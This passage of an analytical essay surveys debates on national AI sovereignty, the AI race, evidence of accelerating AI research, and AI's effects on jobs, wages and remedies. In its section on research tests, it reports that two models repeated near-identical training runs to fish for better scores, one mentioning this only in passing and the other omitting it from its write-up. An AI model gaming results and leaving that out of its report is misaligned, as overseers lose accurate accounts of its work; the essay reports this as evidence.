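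Supporters of independence can reply that a country needs protection only where losing access would do the most damage. The health ministry in the example could store spare chips and keep a tested copy of an open model for much less than the cost of building a chip industry. A country can also protect itself by making something others need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so an American government that cut Europe off would risk its own supply. This leverage may protect Europe better than a complete but second-rate set of European products, if European governments are willing to threaten to withhold the machines.

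### Who sells sovereignty

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has told governments that every country needs its own AI. He profits when they agree, because most of them will buy Nvidia's chips. American cloud companies also sell "sovereign" services from data centres in Europe. But the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets US authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American government without France's permission.

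Advocates of national power may also have a commercial interest in what they propose. Robbins writes in *The Technological Republic (Review)* that Karp and Zamiska's book builds towards the conclusion "that Palantir is the answer to the world's problems". European cloud companies would likewise benefit if governments followed *EuroStack*'s advice to buy European.

A product can be useful even when its seller has an interest in promoting it. A government that owns its chips, for example, has more control than one that rents them. A buyer can test a seller's claim of sovereignty by asking what would still work a week, a year and five years after the seller withdrew. Chips in a government's own building would do well on this test, at least at first, but a "sovereign" service that needs daily software updates from a company in Seattle might fail within weeks.

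### Does seeking a lead make the race worse?

*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Aschenbrenner for barely considering a pause and for being too pessimistic about cooperation. A Chinese leader who believed *Situational Awareness* would expect an American lead to leave China defenceless, and so would have strong reasons to race, steal the technology or attack first. Aschenbrenner writes that "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous". His promise of a generous deal would reassure China only if China trusted America to keep its word once America no longer had to.

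Aschenbrenner would reply that China will compete whatever America does, and that a country can take the time to be careful only if it is ahead. That is a good reason not to fall behind. But if Amodei is right that America leads China by six to twelve months at most, a six-month delay would use up at least half the lead. The leading country would also have to be willing to stop, which is hardest for a government that has promised its voters dominance.

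Lawfare objects that if superintelligence is only a few years away, governments can justify almost anything to build it first. They might take over AI companies or exclude foreign researchers, which could hinder AI safety research. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues also point out in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* that this kind of plan assumes people can control a superintelligence once they have built one. If they cannot, the country that wins the race would lose along with the others.

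The pursuit of national independence in AI threatens other countries less than the pursuit of national power. A country that runs an open model in its hospitals, for example, poses no threat to its neighbours by doing so. Seeking independence would add to the AI race mainly if a large country decided that it could be independent only by building its own frontier models.

### National and democratic control

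A national government can control AI without giving the public any say. Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that a country is more likely to slide into authoritarianism when national security needs coincide with AI that makes it easy to gather information on citizens. An independent country can run such AI without a foreign supplier's permission.

Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would still be safer with a democratic government than with a private company. He says that courts, elections and constitutions have restrained American governments for over two hundred years, while the arrangements AI companies made to govern themselves failed the first time they were tested. This is a strong argument against giving a company's chief executive military power.

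However, one of the restraints he lists is that generals refuse illegal orders. Elsewhere he warns that a dictator with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police with perfectly obedient machines, leaving nobody to rebel. An elected president who wanted to stay in power could do the same. Aschenbrenner's project would therefore need new restraints, such as AI systems that refuse illegal orders and require several independent officials to approve the use of force. He wants Congress involved partly to provide checks and balances, but Congress would have trouble supervising a project that most of its members were not allowed to see.

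Countries that want only independence can avoid some of this secrecy. The health ministry could publish its rules for using the model and let courts and outside researchers inspect its records. This would be easier if the model ran on the ministry's own computers rather than a foreign company's servers, but the ministry would still have to choose to do it or be required to by law.

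## How fast AI is changing the economy and research

Aschenbrenner wants America to hurry because he expects AI to match the best AI researchers by the end of 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor expect economic change to take decades. Both forecasts could be right, so testing them requires separate measures of how capable models are, how much AI research they can do, and how much the economy has changed. In 2026, capability rose very fast and research automation made real but uneven progress, while any effect on productivity was still hard to find.

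### Capability

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the losses that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The annual improvement in perplexity, a related measure, rose from about 2 per cent to about 14 per cent. Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to computing power, would suggest a slowdown, because each further cut in loss takes a larger multiple of computing power.

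A less dramatic explanation is that OpenAI was catching up, as gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a page on the forum LessWrong. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and Brockman described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI's own numbers give this some support. Its loss fell quickly between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, before the long stall, which a single line from 2022 to early 2026 does not show. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once the company has used up its backlog of research.

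Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely but notes that OpenAI admits it has only a little test text. Even if the figures are sound, a loss that falls seven times faster does not mean models will become useful seven times sooner.

Progress on broader tests sped up around the time "thinking" models, also called reasoning models, arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up around then on three of its four measures. The exception was based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not trained their models to work within such limits. Some of the acceleration may therefore be limited to the kinds of work that companies focus on.

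### AI that does AI research

Companies already use AI agents to write code, repair their research systems and run experiments. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this AI R&D automation, and reserves "recursive self-improvement" for full automation without human intervention. Much of the argument about speed depends on how far companies have moved towards full automation.

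The best evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concludes that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, probably mostly because of AI's own contribution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic could remove confidential material before publication, and it redacted what METR describes as "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

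Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would imply. Capability grows through bigger training runs as well as better methods. If only the methods have sped up, they must be improving two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

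rate of discovery = √(research work × computing power).

With the same computing power, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much research work, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra then allows for the best ideas running out sooner and estimates roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. Cotra writes that if the gains compounded, a naive extrapolation would put superintelligence within a year.

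Her calculation depends on AI having caused the doubling. A recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts, suggests another cause. OpenAI's models went through a similar doubling in 2024, when the company began training them to reason and coding agents were too weak to help much. Anthropic's doubling may be the same one-off gain from reasoning training, a year later. If so, each company would have sped up once and then continued at a steady pace, and the speedup would not compound. METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted, so outsiders cannot properly compare the two explanations.

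### Two tests of research skill

Public experiments are easier to examine. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. It gave 20 models eight research problems, in areas such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each model only described its experiments. A second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and ran them on a single H100 chip, for up to 40 hours in total. At least two human experts tackled each problem under the same conditions, and the models were compared with the best human attempt.

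Jaffe and Sherburn measured efficiency by chip time. A model that needed 20 hours of chip time to reach a result that took an expert 40 was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

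The quality of the models' final results rose much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months over the whole period with no sign of acceleration. Recently, models have mostly improved in how quickly they reach a good result.

None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented method, but the experts did not invent any either. Most of the experts combined existing techniques, as the better models did. The problems came with a clear score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop.

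*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new technique for the later stages of training. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a human-developed technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain, or 15 per cent after allowing for the extra time its method took. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

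Fable 5 and Sol both repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would raise their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model it was training. It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A person would have to check all such automated research, which removes much of the benefit of the automation. Jaffe and Sherburn found a related weakness in Fable 5.1. It rarely repeated an experiment to measure how much results varied by chance, which the strongest experts did first.

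Epoch AI compared two model attempts to a published success, which is unfair to the models in one respect, because most human researchers with the same budget would probably have failed too. TasteVal is a fairer comparison because people took the same test, but it covers less of a researcher's job. Two newer models also attempted Epoch AI's task. They had probably seen the paper in training and still did not fully match it, so both having an idea and carrying it out remain difficult.

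Neither test covers the choice of which problem to work on. Anthropic built a benchmark for this called TASTE, with 92 pairs of safety research proposals. Its best model chose the proposal that experienced researchers preferred 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and another researcher would score an estimated 77 per cent. In a rerun Sarah Wang published in November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance. These results do not suggest that companies can leave the research agenda to their models yet, although the experts' preferences may be wrong.

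So far, AI is excellent at improving a metric that someone else has chosen, but poor at working unsupervised. Improving a chosen metric is still a large share of AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, so a test from October may soon be out of date.

### Hours of use, productivity and GDP

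In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming reported newer results from the survey of American workers that Narayanan and Kapoor cited for 2024. They estimated that workers used generative AI for 5.7 per cent of all working hours in August 2025, up from 4.1 per cent in November 2024, and workers reported saving time equal to 1.6 per cent of all hours. Averaged across all workers, including those who don't use AI, that is a little over two hours of use in a 40-hour week and a saving of about 38 minutes. These figures are more than a year old, and use has probably grown since. They also rely on workers' own estimates, and a worker who finishes early does not necessarily produce more.

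Newer evidence also shows wide but shallow use. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, which they mostly completed in June, Carollo, Crane and other Federal Reserve staff (2026) find that adoption is growing rapidly but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they think the causes mostly predate generative AI. They expect large and lasting effects eventually. They cite the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, as one sign that AI is speeding up research. This result is strong evidence of AI's capability but adds almost nothing to this year's output.

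Spending on data centres and the equipment inside them has reached about $840 billion a year, roughly 2.5 per cent of American GDP. Yet Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that the boom has raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to compare the actual economy with one in which spending had stayed on its earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was above that trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP. About three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports, which add to other countries' output, so only the remaining quarter, roughly 0.3 per cent of GDP, added to American output.

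Rising share prices have had about as large an effect as the building boom. People spend more when their investments gain value, and the two effects together have raised GDP by about 0.6 per cent. The gain could disappear if AI shares fell. In *What If?*, which compares several such alternative histories, Furman cautions that the Federal Reserve's model tends to produce small responses and may understate effects.

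Both of Furman's estimates measure the effect of building AI and investing in it. They leave out any gain from using it, which is the subject of Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast. He believes AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

### A program and a prescription

National averages combine work that AI has transformed with work it has barely changed. The transformed work includes programming on Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than anyone could read carefully. Sumner has an interest in Claude's reputation because Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun, but programmers can inspect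 the code and try it.

In Utah, a pilot that began on 5 October lets an AI from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatment to new patients without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, from Becker's Hospital Review, the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and oversight loosens in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews each one afterwards until the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample.

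Choosing an acne cream is probably easier than rewriting Bun, so ability does not explain the difference. The old version of Bun showed what the new one should do, and a computer could run the same tests on both within minutes. Sumner needed nobody's permission to try, and he could keep using the old version if the new one failed. An acne treatment takes weeks to work, and a patient cannot undo a bad reaction. The state also has to decide who is responsible for mistakes.

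Gathering evidence would take time even if the AI were perfect. If a treatment causes a serious reaction in one patient in 1,000, there is about a 61 per cent chance that none of the first 500 patients will have it. A trial would need about 3,000 patients for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. A smarter model might predict the reaction, but regulators would still want to check whether the prediction was right.

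Passing tests does not guarantee good software. METR's *Notes* summarise a study from March in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a well-known benchmark's tests. In medicine, Utah has shown that a government can let an AI prescribe before the evidence is complete, as long as it starts with a low-risk condition and close supervision. If other states copy the scheme, medicine may change faster than its history suggests.

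AI research is more like Bun than like prescribing, because researchers can score many experiments automatically, a failed experiment wastes only money and computing time, and hardly any outside body has to approve the work. The field could speed up enormously while most of the economy changed little.

### Forecasts of different milestones

Two recent forecasts seem to be more than 20 years apart. One is the *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. All its forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development substantially. Before this update, even the forecaster who expected such AI soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

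The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) about a broader milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming it happens this century.

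These dates do not contradict each other, because an AI could replace the best AI researchers and still be worse than a good family lawyer. But different definitions explain only part of the gap. The AI Futures Project's forecasters also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a milestone about as demanding as the panel's. They expect automated researchers to remove the remaining weaknesses quickly, whereas the panel's dates leave room for decades of further work.

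Some of the difference may be due to timing. The panel answered in April and May, before METR had examined Anthropic and before OpenAI had published its losses. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on the estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. If Anthropic's doubling turns out to be a late gain from reasoning, the new forecast will lose its main support. Such forecasts are also sensitive to the trends put into them. When Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's recent trend into the AI Futures Project's model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, though they call this a naive extrapolation.

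### What the two sides agree on

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written jointly by people from both sides and published in the magazine Asterisk in November 2025, sets out where they agreed. Both sides held that AI will be at least as important as the internet and will behave like a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", roughly a system that can do the full range of human mental work. Strong AGI would not be normal, they agreed, if it arrived and spread in the near future, although it might not arrive this decade. They expected models to reach top marks on most existing benchmarks soon, but thought that AI might go on failing at mundane tasks.

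They agreed on more practical questions than their public argument had suggested. They wrote that nobody has solved alignment, and that AI should not control critical systems or make important decisions. They supported transparency, audits and more technical expertise in government. They thought it generally good for AI to spread through the economy. They also agreed that a secret, rapid cycle of AI improving itself would be bad, and that governments should watch for one.

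Some commonly cited evidence therefore does not help decide between *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor. Weak productivity figures in 2026 do not count against *AI 2027*, which also predicted ordinary economic effects before strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expected high benchmark scores, so those do not count against their view.

The AI Futures Project's forecast would look wrong if companies at the end of 2027 still relied on people to choose research problems and check the results. The idea that progress compounds would also look wrong if Anthropic's pace stayed at double its old rate for several years, or if OpenAI's loss went back to falling by a few hundredths a year. Epoch AI plans to repeat and expand its invention test, and scores that stayed near 15 per cent on methods the models had not seen would also count against the forecast. However, the forecast does not cover a substantial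 deliberate slowdown, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have already held back some training. Unless the AI Futures Project says in advance how much delay counts as substantial, it can blame a missed date on such a slowdown.

The normal technology view would be in doubt if models repeatedly matched new human methods, reported their results honestly, and then made the next generation improve faster still on the same computing power. That would be the discontinuity that Narayanan has said could end the framework. Faster productivity growth would be a less dramatic challenge. American productivity has grown by about 2 per cent a year over the long run. If that rate doubled within three or four years, and economists could trace most of the increase to AI in medicine, finance and law as well as software, the comparison with electricity would no longer hold. A few hundred acne patients in Utah are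 not enough to show a change on that scale, but it would count against Narayanan and Kapoor if most states let AI start patients on riskier drugs by 2029 with only occasional checks by a doctor.

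## What happens to jobs and wages

People can lose their livelihoods to AI long before it changes national productivity figures. A translator may lose most of her clients in a year when GDP hardly moves. People disagree about whether such losses will stay limited, as they did with earlier machines, or spread to most workers.

### What each side predicts

Andreessen expects that endless human wants will keep creating jobs and that wages will rise because technology makes each worker more productive. He points to 2019, when he says the world had more jobs, at higher wages, than ever before.

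Narayanan and Kapoor expect jobs to shift towards supervising AI rather than vanish. They use the sociologist Karen Levy's example of truck drivers, who besides driving also inspect the truck twice a day, keep refrigerated food cold, secure loads, make repairs and deal with customers. Software will probably take over motorway driving long before it can do the rest. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a few occupations, such as copywriting and translation, have already lost many jobs.

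Sanders and Bannon predict that owners will replace workers and keep the gains. The Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff, who work for Sanders, point out that since 1973 productivity has risen by 150 per cent and corporate profits by more than 370 per cent, while the average worker's real wages have fallen by nearly $30 a week. Weekly wages overstate workers' losses, because they leave out health insurance and fall when people work fewer hours. But the figures still weaken Andreessen's case, because they suggest that pay can lag far behind productivity for decades.

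### The lump of labour fallacy

The lump of labour fallacy is the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so every job a machine does leaves one fewer for people. Suppose 100 people each write one report a day, and each report sells for $300. New software lets everyone write two, and competition halves the price. If customers now buy 250 reports a day, employers need 125 writers. If customers buy only 150, employers need 75, and 25 people lose their jobs. But customers then spend $22,500 a day instead of $30,000, and the $7,500 they save can pay for other people's work.

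Anyone who counts the tasks AI can do and subtracts them from total employment is making this mistake, and Sanders's staff came close to it with their estimate of 97 million lost jobs. But even though that reasoning is wrong, the 25 writers may not be able to do the new jobs, and the new jobs may not go to people at all. Earlier machines could each do only a few things, so new wants usually created work for people. If an AI could learn each new job as soon as it appeared, new wants might not create work for people.

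### Comparative advantage

Andreessen's answer is comparative advantage, a principle the economist David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain trade between countries. It holds that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from other people, because time spent on one task can't be spent on another. Andreessen writes that in a free market this "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology".

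Imagine an economy with two kinds of work, writing reports and visiting people who need care.

| | Reports a day | or visits a day | Reports given up for each visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 4 | ¼ |
| AI unit | 100 | 50 | 2 |

The AI unit is better at both tasks, but the person gives up fewer reports for each visit and so has the comparative advantage in visits. If the person makes four more visits instead of writing one report, the AI unit can make four fewer visits and write eight more reports. Total visits stay the same and total reports rise by seven. A trade like this is possible however good the AI becomes, unless it is better than the person by exactly the same factor at both tasks.

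The person's earnings depend on the price of AI. If a unit costs $50 a day, each of its 50 visits costs $1. Nobody would pay a person more than that for the same visit, so someone who makes four a day can earn at most $4. Writing reports would pay only 50 cents. If a unit costs $10,000 a day, a visit costs $200, and the person can earn up to $800.

An AI unit that writes 100 reports a day could cost $10,000 a day if units were scarce and buyers valued each report at $100. Scarce chips and electricity would therefore protect wages. If companies could keep building units cheaply, the price would fall towards the cost of running them, and wages would fall with it. Ricardo's example of trade between England and Portugal did not raise this problem, because the number of countries was fixed.

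Comparative advantage therefore ensures that people have something to trade, but not that they can live on what they get for it. Cheap AI would make many goods cheaper, so $4 would buy more. But people need food and housing, and data centres and machines might compete with them for land and energy.

Andreessen's argument that productivity raises wages has the same weakness. A carer who makes four visits a day at $40 each earns $160. If AI lowers the price of a visit to $1, she earns $4 for the same work.

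The example relies on several assumptions:

- AI can make care visits at all. Today's models cannot wash or dress anyone, so carers do not yet face this limit on their pay.
- Customers do not mind whether a person or a machine comes. If they would pay extra for a person, carers could earn more.
- Anyone can rent as many units as they like at the stated price.
- The person works without AI. A carer who used it to plan her route and write her notes might fit in eight visits, which would double the most she could earn.
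- Employing a person involves no costs besides pay, and no law sets a minimum wage. With a minimum wage above $4 a day, the job would disappear.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the example's premise that AI could take over whole jobs. If they are right, many people will produce more with AI's help and could earn more. If AI also learned to check its own work reliably, wages would depend much more on the price of AI.

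### Young workers in exposed jobs

AI has not caused mass unemployment so far. In *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, Berger (2026) reports that Americans filed fewer than 200,000 new claims for unemployment benefits a week in September, and that there were very few layoffs. Most of the evidence of harm concerns people early in their careers.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. It ranks occupations by exposure, or how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per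 cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest. More experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they already employed. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it to help them work. This gives some support to the fear of replacement, but only for one group of workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained from experience.

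Government records show a similar pattern. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, compared industries within each American state and found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 per cent over ten quarters in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, but stayed stable in less exposed industries.

The size of the effect in the whole economy is much less certain. Between 2022 and 2024, the payroll data show a gap of 13.2 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. A large Census Bureau survey shows a gap of only 2.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, but not for education, health and public administration. The 19 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate for young Americans in general.

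### Is AI the cause?

The main rival explanation is that hiring slowed for ordinary economic reasons. America's central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and some companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. When firms neither hire nor fire much, people entering the job market suffer most. The economists Rodgers and Kassens, whose study CIO Dive summarises, attribute about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to demand for AI skills, which leaves most of it to other causes.

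Interest rates probably explain only part of the gap between jobs that are more and less exposed to AI. Tucker estimates that they account for at most a quarter of the relative decline. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) argues that rates cannot explain why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately. Builders, for example, are sensitive to interest rates but hardly exposed to AI. The gap also kept widening after rates stopped rising and began to fall.

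Education is a harder problem for the AI explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have reduced demand for young graduates. But AI may hurt graduates most, because it is good at what colleges teach. If so, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

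The timing raises doubts too. Tucker found that hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, before most employers could have reorganised around it. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) quotes Andreessen as saying that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do the jobs companies were cutting. The shortfall in the payroll data had already reached 15 per cent by July 2025. If Andreessen is right, AI's abilities at the time cannot explain most of the decline, though employers may have stopped hiring because they expected better AI soon.

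Fairlie and Wu used a monthly government survey to look for a jump in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026. They found no significant rise compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees, even when they counted graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one. This is good evidence against a sudden crisis, but it would not reveal a graduate who gave up on software and took a job in a shop.

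### Employers that adopted AI

A better test compares employers that use AI with similar ones that do not. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers, to official pay records. It compared chatbot users with non-users before and after chatbots arrived. By December 2024 the average effect on earnings and recorded hours was close to zero, and the study could rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than elsewhere.

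They also found some of the new work that Narayanan and Kapoor predict. About 8 per cent of chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of AI where employers did not promote its use, compared with about 17 per cent where employers did. The tasks included checking AI's output and fitting it into existing procedures. Both groups are still small minorities, and the figures measure new tasks rather than new jobs.

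*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study by economists at Denmark's central bank, used later data and found a less reassuring result. It compared employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 with each firm's own earlier trend. By late 2025, employment relative to trend was 11 per cent lower at these firms than at firms without AI. The whole effect came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired less, especially for occupations exposed to AI.

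The extra year explains only part of the disagreement, because the gap Bonin and colleagues found had already reached 6 per cent after two years. The studies also define adoption differently, as Bonin and colleagues rely on an official survey of firms, while Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers whether their employers encouraged chatbot use. Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, since a small firm that had already decided to keep its workforce small might adopt AI and hire less as part of that plan. They also attribute only about a quarter of the fall in employment in exposed industries to adoption. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, likewise found a larger fall in permanent hires of young people in exposed occupations, but no significant difference in total employment between firms that used AI heavily and other firms.

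### Wages

Most of these studies find little change in pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base salaries between more and less exposed jobs, though their records leave out bonuses and shares. Bonin and colleagues find no effect on wages. Tucker finds only slightly slower earnings growth for young workers in exposed industries.

The exception is *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo. It compared 321 occupations and found that real wage growth fell by 6.7 per cent in those that used AI most, with no effect on employment. It estimated the fall at 24.3 per cent for service workers and found no significant effect on top earners. An effect that large should be visible in payroll records. In a comparison of occupations, a change in who does a job can also look like a change in what it pays.

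Stable wages do not yet rule out the $4 carer, for two reasons. Employers rarely cut existing employees' pay, so weaker demand for workers tends to show up first in hiring. Today's AI also cannot do most jobs from start to finish.

### Remedies

Each of the main remedies suits a different forecast.

| Remedy | Who backs it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The Trump administration's AI Action Plan | Other jobs exist and pay enough to live on |
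| Basic income | Andrew Yang, a Democratic presidential candidate in 2020 | Many people will be unable to earn a living |
| Shared ownership | Sanders | AI's owners will take income that once went to workers |
| Shorter hours | Sanders and Representative Mark Takano | Workers will produce more, and employers will still need them |
| Taxes on automation | Sanders | Companies will replace workers, and the state can put the money to better use |

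Retraining fits the predictions of Andreessen and of Narayanan and Kapoor. It has some support so far, since young people's employment is growing in occupations less exposed to AI. The earnings of Danish chatbot users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', though ambitious people may be more likely both to use chatbots and to change jobs. Retraining would fail if AI soon threatened the new job too.

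A basic income would help even if nobody needed human workers. Yang proposed $1,000 a month for every American adult, which would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or roughly a tenth of GDP. Andreessen and Hawley object that people need to be useful. In a three-year trial by the nonprofit OpenResearch, people who received $1,000 a month worked only about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group. However, they knew the payments would end, so a permanent income might reduce work more.

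Sanders also wants the public to own half of the AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), according to *The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us* (Hale, 2026). Unlike his plan to give employees stock, this could help people without jobs. But if the fund held $2 trillion in shares and paid out 4 per cent a year, each of 340 million Americans would get only about $235 a year. The payments could replace wages only if AI profits became enormous. If competition passed most of the gains on to customers, as Andreessen expects, the fund would earn much less.

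Sanders and Takano have put a 32-hour week into a bill, according to Sataua (2026) in *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers, it should bring*. The shorter week would suit a future in which AI helps people work. It is a coherent way to share productivity gains, but using it to create jobs by dividing up the existing work would repeat the lump of labour fallacy. If AI could already do the job, raising the hourly cost of workers would give employers another reason to replace them.

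A tax on AI has the opposite effect. In the care example, a $450 tax on a $50 unit would raise the cost of a visit from $1 to $10, so a carer could earn up to $40 a day. But everyone who needed care would pay ten times as much. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a proposal to tax tokens, the fragments of text that models process, and spend the money on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. The state could then pay carers more than they would earn in the market. For people who value work for its own sake, this would be better than a basic income. But a token tax falls equally on a company that replaces its call centre with AI and on a nurse who uses AI to check a dose.

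### What would separate the predictions

Wages in jobs that AI can do from start to finish would be the most direct test. If pay in those jobs fell towards the price of the AI while people kept working, Andreessen would be right about employment but wrong about wages. His prediction would look much stronger if AI became cheap and capable and real pay still rose for ordinary workers. Sanders's prediction would gain support if profits grew, workers' share of national income fell, and the decline in employment spread from people in their twenties to those in their forties.

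The useful figure for Narayanan and Kapoor is the number of paid hours people spend specifying and checking AI's work. Statistical agencies could track it by repeating the Danish survey every year. If those hours grew and then shrank as AI systems began checking one another, supervision would turn out to be only a stage before AI replaced the workers.

The American recovery offers a way to test whether a weak economy, rather than AI, explains young workers' troubles. Berger notes that job postings on Indeed have stopped falling after almost four years. If hiring picks up generally and young people in occupations exposed to AI still fall behind, a weak economy will no longer explain the gap. Researchers could learn more from records that covered every employer, including new firms, and showed each worker's age and occupation and whether the firm used AI. Companies could help by introducing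 AI in a randomly chosen half of their branches and publishing what happened to hiring and pay in both halves.

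## Who should control the most capable models

Who gains from AI depends partly on who controls it. The founders of e/acc fear control by the state, populists fear control by a few rich companies, and advocates of sovereignty fear control by a foreign power. Supporters of pacing also fear that anyone could get hold of dangerous models. Arguments about openness are partly about state power, because a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of the model, and a government can then no longer control it through the developer. A developer that keeps the weights private retains control, as does any government that can give it orders.

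### The case for open weights

Open weights let people use AI without depending on the company that made it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa can point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis even without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone.

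Open models also compete with closed ones. In September the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on a general index and cost 60 per cent as much.

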